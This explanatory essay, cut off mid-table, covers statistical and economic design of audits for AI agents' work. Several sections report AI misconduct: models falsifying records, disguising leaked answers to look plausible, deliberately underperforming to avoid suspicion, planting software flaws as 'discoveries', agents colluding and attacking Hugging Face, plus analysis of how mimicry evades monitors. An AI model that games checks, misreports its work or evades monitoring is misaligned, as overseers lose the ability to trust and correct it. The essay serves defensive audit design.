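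The auditor should draw single tasks from the whole period, not whole batches. Suppose an agent did 50 tasks a week for 50 weeks, and all 25 of its faulty tasks fell in one week. Auditing every task from six random weeks takes 300 audits and has a 12% chance of including the bad week. The same 300 audits spread randomly over all 50 weeks have a 96% chance of including at least one faulty task.

A clean sample doesn't prove that all the work is sound. If the company audits 299 tasks and finds no faults, it can be fairly confident only that less than 1% of all tasks are faulty, and that assumes the audits catch every fault.

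### Measuring what the triggers miss

Suppose for simplicity that audits at the company with 1,000 work streams are perfect. Its trigger flags 41 streams, and the company audits all of them and finds 12 faulty. It then audits 200 of the other 959 at random and finds 2 faulty. Dividing 14 faults by 241 audits gives 5.8%, which far overestimates the base rate because the company audited every flagged stream but only about a fifth of the rest.

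To correct for this, the company counts each unflagged stream it audited as 959 ÷ 200, or about 4.8 streams. The estimated number of faulty streams is then 12 + 2 × 4.8 = 21.6, which gives a base rate of 2.2% and a detection rate for the trigger of 12 ÷ 21.6, or 56%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weighting for AI answers when a judge reviews all the flagged ones and a random share of the others. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unstable when that share is small.

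The estimated detection rate in the example is already unstable because only two faults were found among the unflagged streams. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 30% to about 86%. The company can narrow this range by pooling several months of random audits, as long as the agents and the trigger didn't change during that time.

### The TEMPER study

Medical researchers have compared flagged work with unflagged work. Clinical trials often run at many hospitals, and staff at a central office use warning signs in the data, called triggers, to decide which hospitals to visit. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or Routine Site Monitoring Visits for Randomised Controlled Trials*, tested this practice in three large cancer trials. In their TEMPER study, they matched each of 42 hospitals that had set off triggers with one that had not, and monitors visited both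 within four weeks of each other.

| Hospitals with at least one new major or critical problem | Triggered | Untriggered | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 points (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| Leaving out problems with renewed consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 points (8.0 to 44.4) |

The matched visits showed that the untriggered hospitals were almost as bad as the triggered ones. If the monitors had visited only the triggered hospitals, they would have found serious problems at 88% of them and might have concluded that the triggers worked very well.

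The second row leaves out failures to ask patients for consent again after the trial information changed. A review committee that did not know which hospitals had been triggered recommended this analysis. Without those failures, the triggers distinguished between hospitals much better, so how well a trigger appears to work can depend on what counts as a fault. Stenning and colleagues concluded that the triggers did not discriminate well enough but might be useful if improved.

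With 42 pairs, the study could not rule out a substantial difference even in the first row. Its triggers were also based mainly on signs of poor conduct, so it doesn't show how well triggers for results that are too good or too uniform would work. But a company can copy the design by pairing some flagged work streams with similar unflagged ones and giving both to auditors who don't know which is which. If faults are about equally common in both, the trigger adds expense without doing much better than random selection.

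### Auditing more where mistakes cost more

A simple random sample gives every task the same chance of being audited, although some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose an agent pays 900 invoices of $200 and 100 invoices of $20,000. About 2% of the payments in each group are wrong, and a wrong payment loses the whole amount. The company can audit 100 payments and wants to know how much money it is losing.

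It can *stratify*, which means dividing the work into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. A rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the most precise estimate of the total for a fixed number of audits. Each group's share of the audits is proportional to

number of tasks × standard deviation of the loss per task.

The standard deviation is the invoice value times √(0.02 × 0.98), or $28 for a small invoice and $2,800 for a large one.

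| | Small invoices | Large invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of invoices | 900 | 100 |
| Audits if shared out by number | 90 | 10 |
| Audits under Neyman's rule | 8 | 92 |

The expected loss is about $44,000. If the company allocates audits in proportion to the number of items in each group, its estimate of the loss has a standard error of about $84,000, which makes the estimate useless. Neyman's rule reduces the standard error to about $12,000.

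However, eight audits have only a 15% chance of including at least one of the wrong small payments. If those payments share a fault that could later spread to large ones, the company would probably miss it. The company can set a minimum number of audits for every group. A minimum of 30 would raise the chance to 45%. Every group should have some chance of being audited, because otherwise the company would learn nothing about it.

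The groups should reflect avoidable losses, which also determine whether a single audit is worth its cost. A $200 payment that mistakenly closes a customer's account may belong with the large invoices.

### An unpredictable draw

A draw is unpredictable only if nobody who can affect the work knows the result until the work is finished. Auditing every tenth task fails this test, and so does choosing Monday's sample before Monday's work begins. A weekly quota can also fail, because if the company always audits five tasks a week and has done all five by Thursday, it won't audit Friday's work.

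Agarwal and colleagues suggest making the draw after the answer is final and hiding it from the agents. For delegated work, the company can run the draw on a system that neither the agent nor its team can read. It should also record how it made the draw, so it can later show that nobody replaced an awkward choice with an easier one.

Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries since 2003 to decide which municipalities to audit. It holds them alongside the national lottery, so people can see that officials did not pick the municipalities. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) describes a second draw that decides which local projects the auditors inspect. Auditors who find clear evidence of corruption outside those projects have to ask the central office for a new inspection order.

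According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a municipality that has just been audited can't be chosen again until several lotteries have passed. This spreads the audits around, but mayors also know when they are safe from another audit. A company should put an audited work stream straight back into the draw.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study deterrence with the *inspection game*, in which a worker decides whether to cheat and a company decides whether to audit. In one example, an audit costs the company 1 and always finds cheating in time to correct it. Undetected cheating costs the company 10 and earns the worker 2. A worker who is caught loses 8.

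| | Company audits | Company does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Worker is honest | Worker 0, company −1 | Worker 0, company 0 |
| Worker cheats | Worker −8, company −1 | Worker +2, company −10 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the company always audits, the worker stays honest and the audits are wasted. If the company then stops auditing, the worker has a reason to cheat, which gives the company a reason to resume auditing.

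The game has a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that make the other side's options equally good. If the company audits with probability a, cheating earns the worker an average of 2(1 − a) − 8a. When a is 20%, this equals 0, which is what honesty earns. If the worker cheats with probability c, not auditing costs the company an average of 10c. When c is 10%, this equals the cost of an audit. So the company audits 20% of the time, and the worker cheats 10% of the time.

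A harsher penalty doesn't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If a worker who is caught loses 18 instead of 8, the company needs to audit only 10% of the time, but the worker still cheats 10% of the time, because that rate depends on the company's costs. Cheating does fall when audits are cheaper, to 5% of the time if an audit costs 0.5.

The company does much better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance and the worker believes it will keep to that rate. At a rate of 21%, cheating loses the worker money on average, so the worker stays honest. The company then pays an average of 0.21 per job, compared with 1 in the mixed equilibrium. Keeping to the rate is hard after months of audits that find nothing, because each new audit looks like a waste of money.

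### What theory says about the best audits

Economists have also worked out which reports to audit. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor who funds a business but has to pay to check its profits. If the investor decides when to check by a fixed rule, without randomness, the best contract resembles a loan. The owner repays a set amount, and the investor checks the books only when the owner claims to be unable to pay.

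An owner has nothing to gain from inventing high profits, so the investor doesn't check claims of them. An AI agent usually has more to gain from falsely reporting success than failure, so most audits should go to reported successes. Some reports of failure need audits too, because an agent can raise its success rate on the tasks it keeps by handing back difficult ones.

Townsend recognised that checking at random could be cheaper than checking by a fixed rule. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed that random audits are best when the person reporting dislikes risk, and that people whose reports prove truthful should get a reward.

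Suppose a false report gains a contractor $100, and a contractor who is caught has to give that back and pay another $300. If the company audits each report with probability q, lying earns an average of 100 − 400q dollars, so it loses money on average when q is above 25%. Auditing every report would cost almost four times as much as auditing just over 25% of them, for the same effect. If the company also pays honest contractors $100 whenever an audit confirms their report, honesty earns an average of 100q dollars, and the necessary audit rate drops to 20%. The company can lower its standard fee by $20 to cover these rewards, and an honest contractor still earns the same on average.

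These results assume that the contractor knows the odds and that audits are accurate. If audits often wrongly find honest work dishonest, the contractor has less reason to be honest.

### Roads, municipalities and taxpayers

Field experiments show how closely real people behave like the worker in these models. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with government money. A village's project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, the study's staff told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain, and the government audit agency later confirmed this by letter.

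To find out how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers who were independent of the auditors. They dug ten holes in each road to measure the sand, rocks and gravel, asked suppliers about prices, and asked workers about wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to see how much material normally disappears during construction.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads' main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.058), though it was clearer when Olken included related works such as culverts (p = 0.034). The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

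Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, and prosecutions were rare. The audits had the largest effect where the village head would soon face re-election and so had more to lose. An audit that is sure to happen is therefore still a weak deterrent if it produces little proof or leads to no penalty.

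The audits also had side effects. More of the jobs went to project officials' relatives, and the auditors did not check who was hired. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, later used Olken's experiment to argue that audits can displace other checks. They found that encouraging villagers to monitor the project reduced missing spending only where there was no audit. Staff who use an AI agent's work might likewise stop reporting oddities if they think the auditors will find them.

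Avis and colleagues used Brazil's audit lotteries to compare municipalities facing their first audit with others that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in those audited before. If mayors had known the exact odds of an audit, a past audit should have made little difference. Avis and colleagues think mayors were unsure of the odds and raised their estimates after being audited. In places with local media, where mayors were more likely to hear about audits nearby, corruption also fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbouring municipality audited.

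The audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement. The same may be true of delegated work, because the threat of an audit can discourage cutting corners but can't make anyone capable of a task that is beyond them.

Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that temporarily raised the risk of an audit. The federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. The announcement raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

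*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns in Denmark. Half, chosen at random, had a thorough audit, and the rest had none. The next year, people chosen at random from both halves received letters threatening an audit. Both a past audit and a letter led people to report more of the income that only they could declare, and letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect.

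The type of income made a much bigger difference. Kleven and colleagues estimated that the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that employers, banks or others also reported to the tax office, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. The experiment did not assign people to types of income, so other differences between taxpayers may explain part of the gap. The gap still suggests that a company should collect independent records of as much of the agent's work as it can, and focus its random audits on the rest. For the shop agent, the network records already show which pages it opened, so the audits can focus on whether it copied the hours correctly.

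### Does a penalty mean anything to an AI agent?

The villagers, mayors and taxpayers in these studies had money, jobs or reputations to lose. When an audit finds a fault in an AI agent's work, the agent changes only if someone alters its model, instructions or memory. Withholding payment affects a company, and a bad audit record may affect the team that runs the agent.

Telling the agent about audits might still change its work, because the warning becomes part of its instructions. Stricter instructions sharply reduced cheating in some of the ImpossibleBench tests. A company can test this by copying the Danish letters, adding a notice about audits to the instructions for a random half of the tasks and then auditing an equal random sample from each half. If the fault rates are the same, the company has no reason to count on deterrence, but it still needs random audits to find faults and measure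 how well its triggers work.

The firm that supplies the model does have money at stake. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) consider a provider that could secretly use a cheaper model than the customer expects. The customer runs a cheap test on the work, decides whether to pay for a closer inspection, and bases the payment on the results.

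In this model, no random inspection contract is the best one, because the customer can always save money by inspecting less often and paying a larger bonus. Suppose the provider saves $2 a job by using a cheaper AI model, and an inspection always reveals the switch. The customer could inspect 10% of jobs and pay a $20 bonus for each one that passes, or inspect 1% and pay $200. The average bonus is $2 a job either way, but the second contract needs a tenth of the inspections. In practice, bonuses can't keep growing like this. If the customer inspected one job in a million, the bonus would have to be $2 million, which few customers could pay and few providers would accept at those odds.

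Saig and colleagues describe two restrictions that solve this. Under the first, an inspection can only lower the payment, so there is no large bonus. Under the second, the customer cannot promise to inspect at a set rate, so the payments must make inspecting and not inspecting equally attractive to the customer, as in the inspection game. A best contract exists under either restriction, and in some cases it uses random inspection because that costs less than any fixed rule.

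They also calculated contracts with fixed inspection rules, using the pass rates of six OpenAI models on real software repairs. The customer first ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the best rule was to run them only if the first two had both passed. At higher prices, the best rule was to run them only if both had failed, and at still higher prices, not to run them at all.

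Developers can also apply penalties in training. Agarwal and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, which doesn't require assuming that the agent thinks about rewards. They trained one copy of a small language model to write programs and another to challenge faulty ones, and either could decline to act.

When the rewards stayed at their default values, the auditing model declined to challenge answers 99.7% of the time partway through training, although about 60% of the programming model's answers were still wrong at the end. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the rewards gave it too little reason to keep checking once correct programs became more common. A company has the same difficulty keeping to its audit rate after a run of clean results.

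Adjusting the rewards during training worked better. The share of answers that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%. On a separate set of 400 tasks, the share was 57%, compared with 84% under simple fixed rewards. However, the model trained with adjusted rewards solved fewer tasks because it declined more often. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

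They also propose adding hidden random reviews to training. A judge, such as a person, reviews every answer that the auditing model flags and a random share of the rest. This way, some errors can be caught even if the auditing model never flags anything, and a fault in an unflagged answer can count against both the auditing model and the model that wrote the answer. Answers the judge hasn't reviewed must not be recorded as correct.

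Suppose the auditing model flags half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, and the judge reviews every flagged answer and a random 10% of the rest. The judge then sees 55% of the wrong answers, including 5% from the random reviews, and 14.5% of the right ones. If it condemns 90% of the wrong answers it sees and 5% of the right ones, a wrong answer has a 49.5% chance of a penalty and a right one has a 0.7% chance. To deter wrong answers, the penalty therefore has to be about twice what the programming model gains from one.

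If the auditing model stops flagging, only the random reviews remain. The chance of a penalty falls to 9% for a wrong answer and 0.5% for a right one, so the penalty has to be about 12 times the gain to deter wrong answers. Random review preserves some deterrence, but at a low rate it is a poor substitute for a working auditing model. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this protocol. Like any other training signal, the protocol can't penalise faults that the judge fails to recognise.

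## When the agent can predict the trigger

An agent that knows what its auditor looks for may do faulty work that looks honest. Suppose the shop agent invents opening hours, but reports that it couldn't find the hours for 8% of the shops one week and 11% the next, as an honest agent might. Its results are neither too good nor too even, so no trigger fires. This is *mimicry*, which means giving faulty work the same statistics as honest work, including plausible flaws. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) used the term "mimicry attack" for a computer intrusion disguised as a program's normal behaviour.

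### How faulty work comes to look honest

An agent can invent results with a realistic spread without trying to. A language model has learned from descriptions of real shops, so the opening hours it invents will tend to be shorter on Sundays and longer before Christmas.

Training that rewards unflagged work can have the same effect, because the agent may learn to make its faulty work look ordinary instead of producing less of it. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity for patterns linked to deception and reward hacking, but never used those patterns to reward or penalise the model. It did sometimes fix problems in the training tasks that the monitoring revealed.

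An agent may also work out who will check its results and how. In one training episode, Anthropic's model had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and falsely labeled its program as macro-free. The model's written reasoning did not mention a grader, but a tool that translates its internal activity into words suggested that it was trying to fool one. That tool can invent details, and Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected the model's behavior.

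A version of Mythos Preview was not consistently good at predicting whether a monitor would catch it. Anthropic told the model to attempt a forbidden side task only when it was confident that the monitor would miss the attempt. On one benchmark, under the most cautious instructions, it attempted only one task, which the monitor consistently missed. On another, it made fewer attempts but chose the wrong tasks, and a smaller share of them escaped notice. Anthropic had refined the instructions on the first benchmark, so the second probably better indicates how well the model would predict an unfamiliar check.

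### The most that a trigger can detect

However well an auditor designs a trigger, it can't separate honest from faulty work that looks the same. To see why, imagine a list of every set of results that an agent could report. A trigger flags some of the entries on the list. Its false alarm rate is the probability that honest work produces one of those entries, and its detection rate is the probability that faulty work does. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any choice of entries. A trigger is one such choice, so its own difference can't be larger than that:

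detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance.

If the false alarm rate is 1% and the distance is 0.05, the trigger detects at most 6% of faulty work. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives the same example for software that tries to detect AI-written essays. For the company with 1,000 work streams, 2% of them faulty, such a trigger would at best flag about one faulty stream along with ten honest ones.

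The real detection rate can be much lower than 6%. Suppose honest and faulty batches of 50 tasks have these results:

| Successes in a week | Honest work | Faulty work |
|---|---|---|
| 44 or fewer | 30% | 28% |
| Exactly 45 | 40% | 45% |
| 46 or more | 30% | 27% |

The distance is 0.05 because the largest difference between faulty and honest work is 5 percentage points, for weeks with exactly 45 successes. Flagging all those weeks would catch 45% of the faulty weeks but also 40% of the honest ones. The auditor could reduce false alarms to 1% by flagging a random one in 40 of the weeks with 45 successes, but this would catch only 1.1% of faulty weeks. At that false alarm rate, a trigger can catch close to 6% of faulty work only if about 5% of faulty work has results that honest work would almost never produce, such as a score above the ceiling.

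Changing the threshold trades false alarms for missed cases without removing the overlap. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes this point about AI-written text and adds that perfect detection would require that the two sources never produce the same text. When half the texts come from each source, the lowest possible error rate is half of (1 − distance), according to *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025). At a distance of 0.05, even the best detector would be wrong 47.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

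The problem gets worse when honest workers differ from one another and the auditor has no baseline for each. Garland considers a university where 10% of students write much as an AI system does, at a distance of 0.05 or less. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must wrongly flag at least 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.05) = 7.5% of students' own essays on average. In a company where 100 of 1,000 honest streams look that much like faulty ones, a trigger with an 80% detection rate would flag at least 75 honest streams. Garland's figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real distances.

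This limit applies to a single essay judged only by its text. Garland suggests collecting more evidence, such as drafts, an oral defence or a profile of each student's writing. An auditor can likewise collect more results or a different kind of evidence.

### Why longer records help

Small differences add up over many tasks. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much evidence an average task provides. For each possible result, the auditor takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under one kind of work than under the other, and then averages these logarithms, weighting each result by how often the first kind of work produces it. If tasks are independent, their divergences add up, so n tasks have a divergence of n × KL. *Uncertainty in Authorship* cites Pinsker's inequality, which says that the distance is at most √(KL ÷ 2). For n tasks, therefore,

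distance ≤ √(n × KL ÷ 2).

With a divergence of 0.0001 per task, the distance for one task is at most 0.007. For 200 tasks, it is at most √(200 × 0.0001 ÷ 2) = 0.1. A trigger with a 1% false alarm rate can therefore detect at most 11% of faulty work.

This formula gives only an upper limit. To see what a trigger could achieve, suppose honest work succeeds 90% of the time and faulty work is reported to succeed about 90.4% of the time, a divergence of roughly 0.0001. The table uses a 1% false alarm rate and a bell-curve approximation.

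| Tasks in the record | Upper limit on detection rate | Best achievable detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 33% | 4.5% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 98% |

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that, in general, detection becomes possible with enough independent samples, even if the two sources are similar. But an agent that does 50 tasks a week would take almost eight years to complete 20,000. Forty work streams with the same set-up would together complete that many in ten weeks, provided the agents all disguised their work in the same way.

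The auditor would also need an extremely accurate baseline. If honest work actually succeeded 90.4% of the time instead of 90%, it would look exactly like the faulty work in the example. Estimating a rate near 90% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires auditing about 90,000 tasks, which few companies could afford.

Longer records may not help if the agent can see its earlier results and adjust the next ones, because the tasks are no longer independent. *Who Wrote This?* similarly states that more text reduces the error to zero only under further assumptions. If the faulty work matches the baseline exactly, the divergence is zero for any number of tasks, and the trigger flags faulty work no more often than honest work.

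### Two cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's system card describes an earlier version of Mythos Preview that disguised a result to avoid suspicion. The model was told to estimate a quantity without reading certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

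The card's introduction seems to describe the same case slightly differently. In that version, the model tried to solve the problem independently and reasoned that its answer should not be too accurate.

If the model submitted the leaked figure, it disguised the interval but left the estimate unchanged. An honest estimate would fall within a hundredth of a standard error of the true value less than 1% of the time. An auditor who knows the true values can therefore look for estimates that are too accurate for their stated uncertainty. One such estimate is weak evidence, but five in a row would be very hard to explain by chance.

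Anthropic found no clear cover-ups like this in the final version of the model. In earlier versions, its automated monitoring found them in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, though Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in other uses.

However, the final version did submit a deliberately worse result in another case. Anthropic had sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 403 of them from the final version. Another model graded them, and a researcher reviewed 20 that it had marked as possibly suspicious. In one of these, the final version had to train a forecasting program. It found the true answers and used them to build programs that were unfairly accurate. One had almost no error, but the final version reasoned that a human reviewer might suspect cheating, so it submitted another with an error of 0.89. The test was pass or fail, so the larger error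 didn't lower its score.

Anthropic listed this as possible sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. It called the example atypical because the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to seem less capable. The model had also found a comment in the scoring code that it read as possibly permitting what it did. In four of the other transcripts, the model chose a lower-scoring answer because it had decided not to cheat, so a deliberately worse submission can also be honest.

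These cases show that a model can take a reviewer's likely suspicions into account, but not how often this happens. One case in 403 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.01% to about 1.4% on tests like these, even if the review caught every case. The review may have missed some, because both models wrote down why they were disguising their results, and a model that didn't would be harder to catch. If monitoring caught only 1% of cover-ups, a detected rate of one in a million would mean a true rate of one in 10,000.

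### What mimicry requires

To imitate honest work, an agent needs to know what it looks like. That is easy if the agent can read the baseline. For example, GPT-4o's artificial clinical data came much closer to real records once researchers gave the model the records' summary statistics. It is harder if the expected results differ between batches. The form-reading agent may know that honest agents average 91%, but not that one office's scanner left marks on Tuesday's forms. Those marks should lower an honest agent's accuracy, so the auditor has a reason to investigate if accuracy on those forms is as high as usual.

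Intrusion detectors offer some evidence that specific baselines help. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns what is normal for each identity on a computer system, instead of using one general standard. In testing, it maintained its performance against attacks padded with normal-looking activity, which had fooled several earlier detectors. Activity that was normal for one identity was suspicious for another. The attacks came from an existing program, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would resist an attack designed against it.

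The imitation also has to cover everything the auditor might measure. In *IDSMorph* (2026), attackers with full knowledge of normal network traffic made their own traffic resemble it, but this reduced the detector's performance by less than 2 points. The pattern of services their traffic contacted was still abnormal. When the attackers also copied legitimate users' patterns of interaction, performance fell by less than 3 points. That result applies only to the imitation tested, and the evidence could disappear if an attacker copied every access the detector observes.

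An agent also needs control over many results, because dispersion is a property of a whole series. If each task runs in a separate session with no shared memory, the agent can't see how many failures it has already reported. It would have to produce failures at random at the right rate, and models may be bad at that. Anthropic told three Claude models to take a harmless action 1% of the time and ran each model 4,000 times in each of five settings, so the correct count was about 40 actions per model in each setting.

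| Help with making a random choice | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Varied tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A suggestion to plan a strategy first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random code in the instructions | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| A suggested method of choosing at random | 14 | 22 | 18 |

Without explicit help, the models never took the action. This is only weak reassurance for an auditor, because an agent that can read its past reports doesn't need to rely on chance, and accidental mimicry doesn't require choosing a rate.

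Lastly, the agent must give up some apparent quality. Madoff could have reported more losing months, but that would have made his fund less attractive to investors. An agent may face the same tradeoff if a company pays it for results, because it earns less by claiming a believable 90% than by claiming 99%. The agent gives up nothing when the scoring is pass or fail, as it was for Mythos Preview, and little when an ordinary result is good enough to keep it in use. Even then, the trigger is somewhat useful because it limits how good the agent can make faulty work look.

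### Checks that work even if the statistics match

A random audit is just as likely to catch invented entries when the work looks ordinary. If 5% of the shop agent's entries are invented, a perfect check of 60 random entries has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, even if the agent's statistics match the baseline exactly. A trigger with a 1% false alarm rate would have only a 1% chance of flagging the same results.

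The detection limit depends on what the auditor measures, so independent evidence can raise it. If the agent invents all its hours, its report may look almost the same as an honest one, but the auditor can tell them apart by calling the shops. Suppose invented hours are wrong for 70% of shops and honestly reported hours for 2%. An auditor who calls ten shops and investigates if three or more contradict the report would catch 99.8% of invented reports, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

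Independent checks still miss some faults, and Huang and colleagues found that less direct hacks escape more often.

### How those checks can fail

Random audits and independent checks fail if the agent can alter the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark that involved breaking into software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successfully falsified passages, although all the falsification it saw was small in scale.

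METR's account is incomplete. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI, the data left out some activity, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even so, an auditor should not assume that a log is independent just because the agent isn't supposed to edit it. A second copy on a separate system would reveal later edits, but not anything the agent falsified before the system copied the log.

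An agent can also create real evidence for a false claim. When asked to find security flaws, earlier versions of Mythos Preview occasionally put flaws into the software and reported them as discoveries. Anthropic saw this only in isolated test environments and found no clear case in the final version. An auditor who examined only the altered software would have confirmed that each flaw existed, so the auditor needs the original software, just as the shop agent's auditor needs the shops' own websites.

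Some agents may work well only when they think someone is watching. In behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns that the model suspected it was being tested, mostly in its internal activity rather than its writing. In ordinary coding sessions, it found such signs in only about 0.3% of turns. When Anthropic suppressed these internal signals in an earlier version, the model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse but only slightly more deceptive. The model could therefore sometimes recognise a test, but this does not seem to explain most of its good behaviour.

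An agent that recognises planted tasks can do them carefully and neglect the rest. The company can avoid this by auditing ordinary work and choosing the sample after the work is finished. But the agent can still neglect any kind of work that it knows the company never audits.

Copies acting together cause a different problem, because an auditor usually treats work streams as separate sources of evidence. In the OpenAI incident, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information that might help the others. A trigger might flag the few that took these risks while the rest benefited from what they learned. Auditing one agent would then miss most of what the group was doing, so the auditor should also check what agents have sent one another and whether several changed their behaviour at the same time.

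None of these checks helps much against a single rare act. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks honestly and makes one fraudulent payment. If the company audits 1% of tasks at random, it has a 1% chance of selecting that payment. A longer record doesn't help either, because the honest tasks look the same as they would in an entirely honest record. If the payment alone is a distance of 0.05 from an honest payment, the whole record is at most 0.05 from an honest record.

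Testing in advance can also miss rare acts. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, 4,000 test runs have a 67% chance of missing it, but it will happen about 100 times in a million real tasks. For actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm, the company should require approval beforehand or limit what the agent can do. For example, it could have a person approve every payment above $10,000.

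### Should triggers be secret?

Keeping a trigger secret makes it harder to avoid. Athletes who knew the old blood limit could stay just under it, and an agent that knows the auditor investigates success rates above 97% can report 96%. But Wagner and Soto wrote that security through obscurity is "rarely a very reliable defense". An agent may find the threshold in a shared folder, or its developers may work it out from which results get audited.

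The company may not notice such a leak, because fewer flags can also mean better work. Suppose a secret trigger detects 60% of faulty streams, but only 6% once the agents know it. If there is a 30% chance that it has already leaked, the expected detection rate is about 44%. That average is misleading because the actual rate is either 60% or 6%. The company should run enough random audits to catch faulty streams even if the trigger detects only 6% of them.

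Publishing a trigger lets outsiders find mistakes in it and lets the teams that run agents challenge a false alarm. FIDE publishes its thresholds for chess, so players know when it will presume that they cheated. Publication can also deter faulty work if the agent or its developer responds to the risk of an audit.

The OpenAI incident shows that publication can have mixed effects. The agents had found an easy way to produce the codes they needed to pass. They concluded from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check. Believing that the check existed discouraged agents from simply submitting the codes, but it also led them to look for ways to falsify their records and fool the scorer. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked,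 so uncertainty about a check can also give agents a reason to investigate it. Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they had no honest way to pass.

A company can publish the kinds of checks it uses, how often it audits and what happens when it flags work. It can keep the exact thresholds, the planted tasks and the random draws secret, and change them regularly to limit the damage from a leak.

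The auditor can also choose at random what to measure. Suppose there are 20 useful measurements of an agent's work, such as its timing, its errors on hard tasks and the order in which it opens files, but each takes staff time to analyse. An agent that knows the auditor always uses the same four only has to imitate those. If the auditor picks four at random after the work is finished, an agent that can imitate 15 of the 20 has a 28% chance of being able to imitate all four.

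## A worked month of audits

Consider an invented company with 100 work streams, each of which completes 100 tasks a month. Five streams are faulty, and 10% of the tasks in each are bad. The other 95 streams are sound, so 50 of the month's 10,000 tasks are bad, or 0.5%. The company can run 300 deep audits of single tasks, and each audit of a bad task has an 80% chance of finding the fault. Its trigger flags 60% of faulty streams and 3% of sound ones.

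The fault rate invented for this example is not extreme. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce found that coding agents severely oversold their results in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection of real work. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can include many tasks and a language model decided which cases were severe.

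The company wants to find as many of the five faulty streams as possible with its 300 audits. A stream counts as found once an audit finds a bad task in it.

### Random audits against a mixed design

The simplest design audits three random tasks in each stream. In a faulty stream, each audit has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance of finding a fault. The chance that all three find nothing is 0.92³ = 77.9%, so the company has a 22.1% chance of finding each faulty stream. It finds an average of 5 × 0.221 = 1.11 faulty streams a month, and in 29% of months (0.92^15) it finds none.

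The mixed design audits 30 random tasks in each flagged stream and allocates the remaining audits at random across the unflagged ones. The table shows this design in two cases, first with the trigger working as described and then with perfect mimicry, where the trigger flags only 3% of faulty streams.

| Step | Trigger works | Perfect mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty streams flagged | 5 × 0.60 = 3 | 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 |
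| Honest streams flagged | 95 × 0.03 = 2.85 | 95 × 0.03 = 2.85 |
| Audits of flagged streams | 5.85 × 30 = 175.5 | 3 × 30 = 90 |
| Random audits left | 300 − 175.5 = 124.5 | 300 − 90 = 210 |
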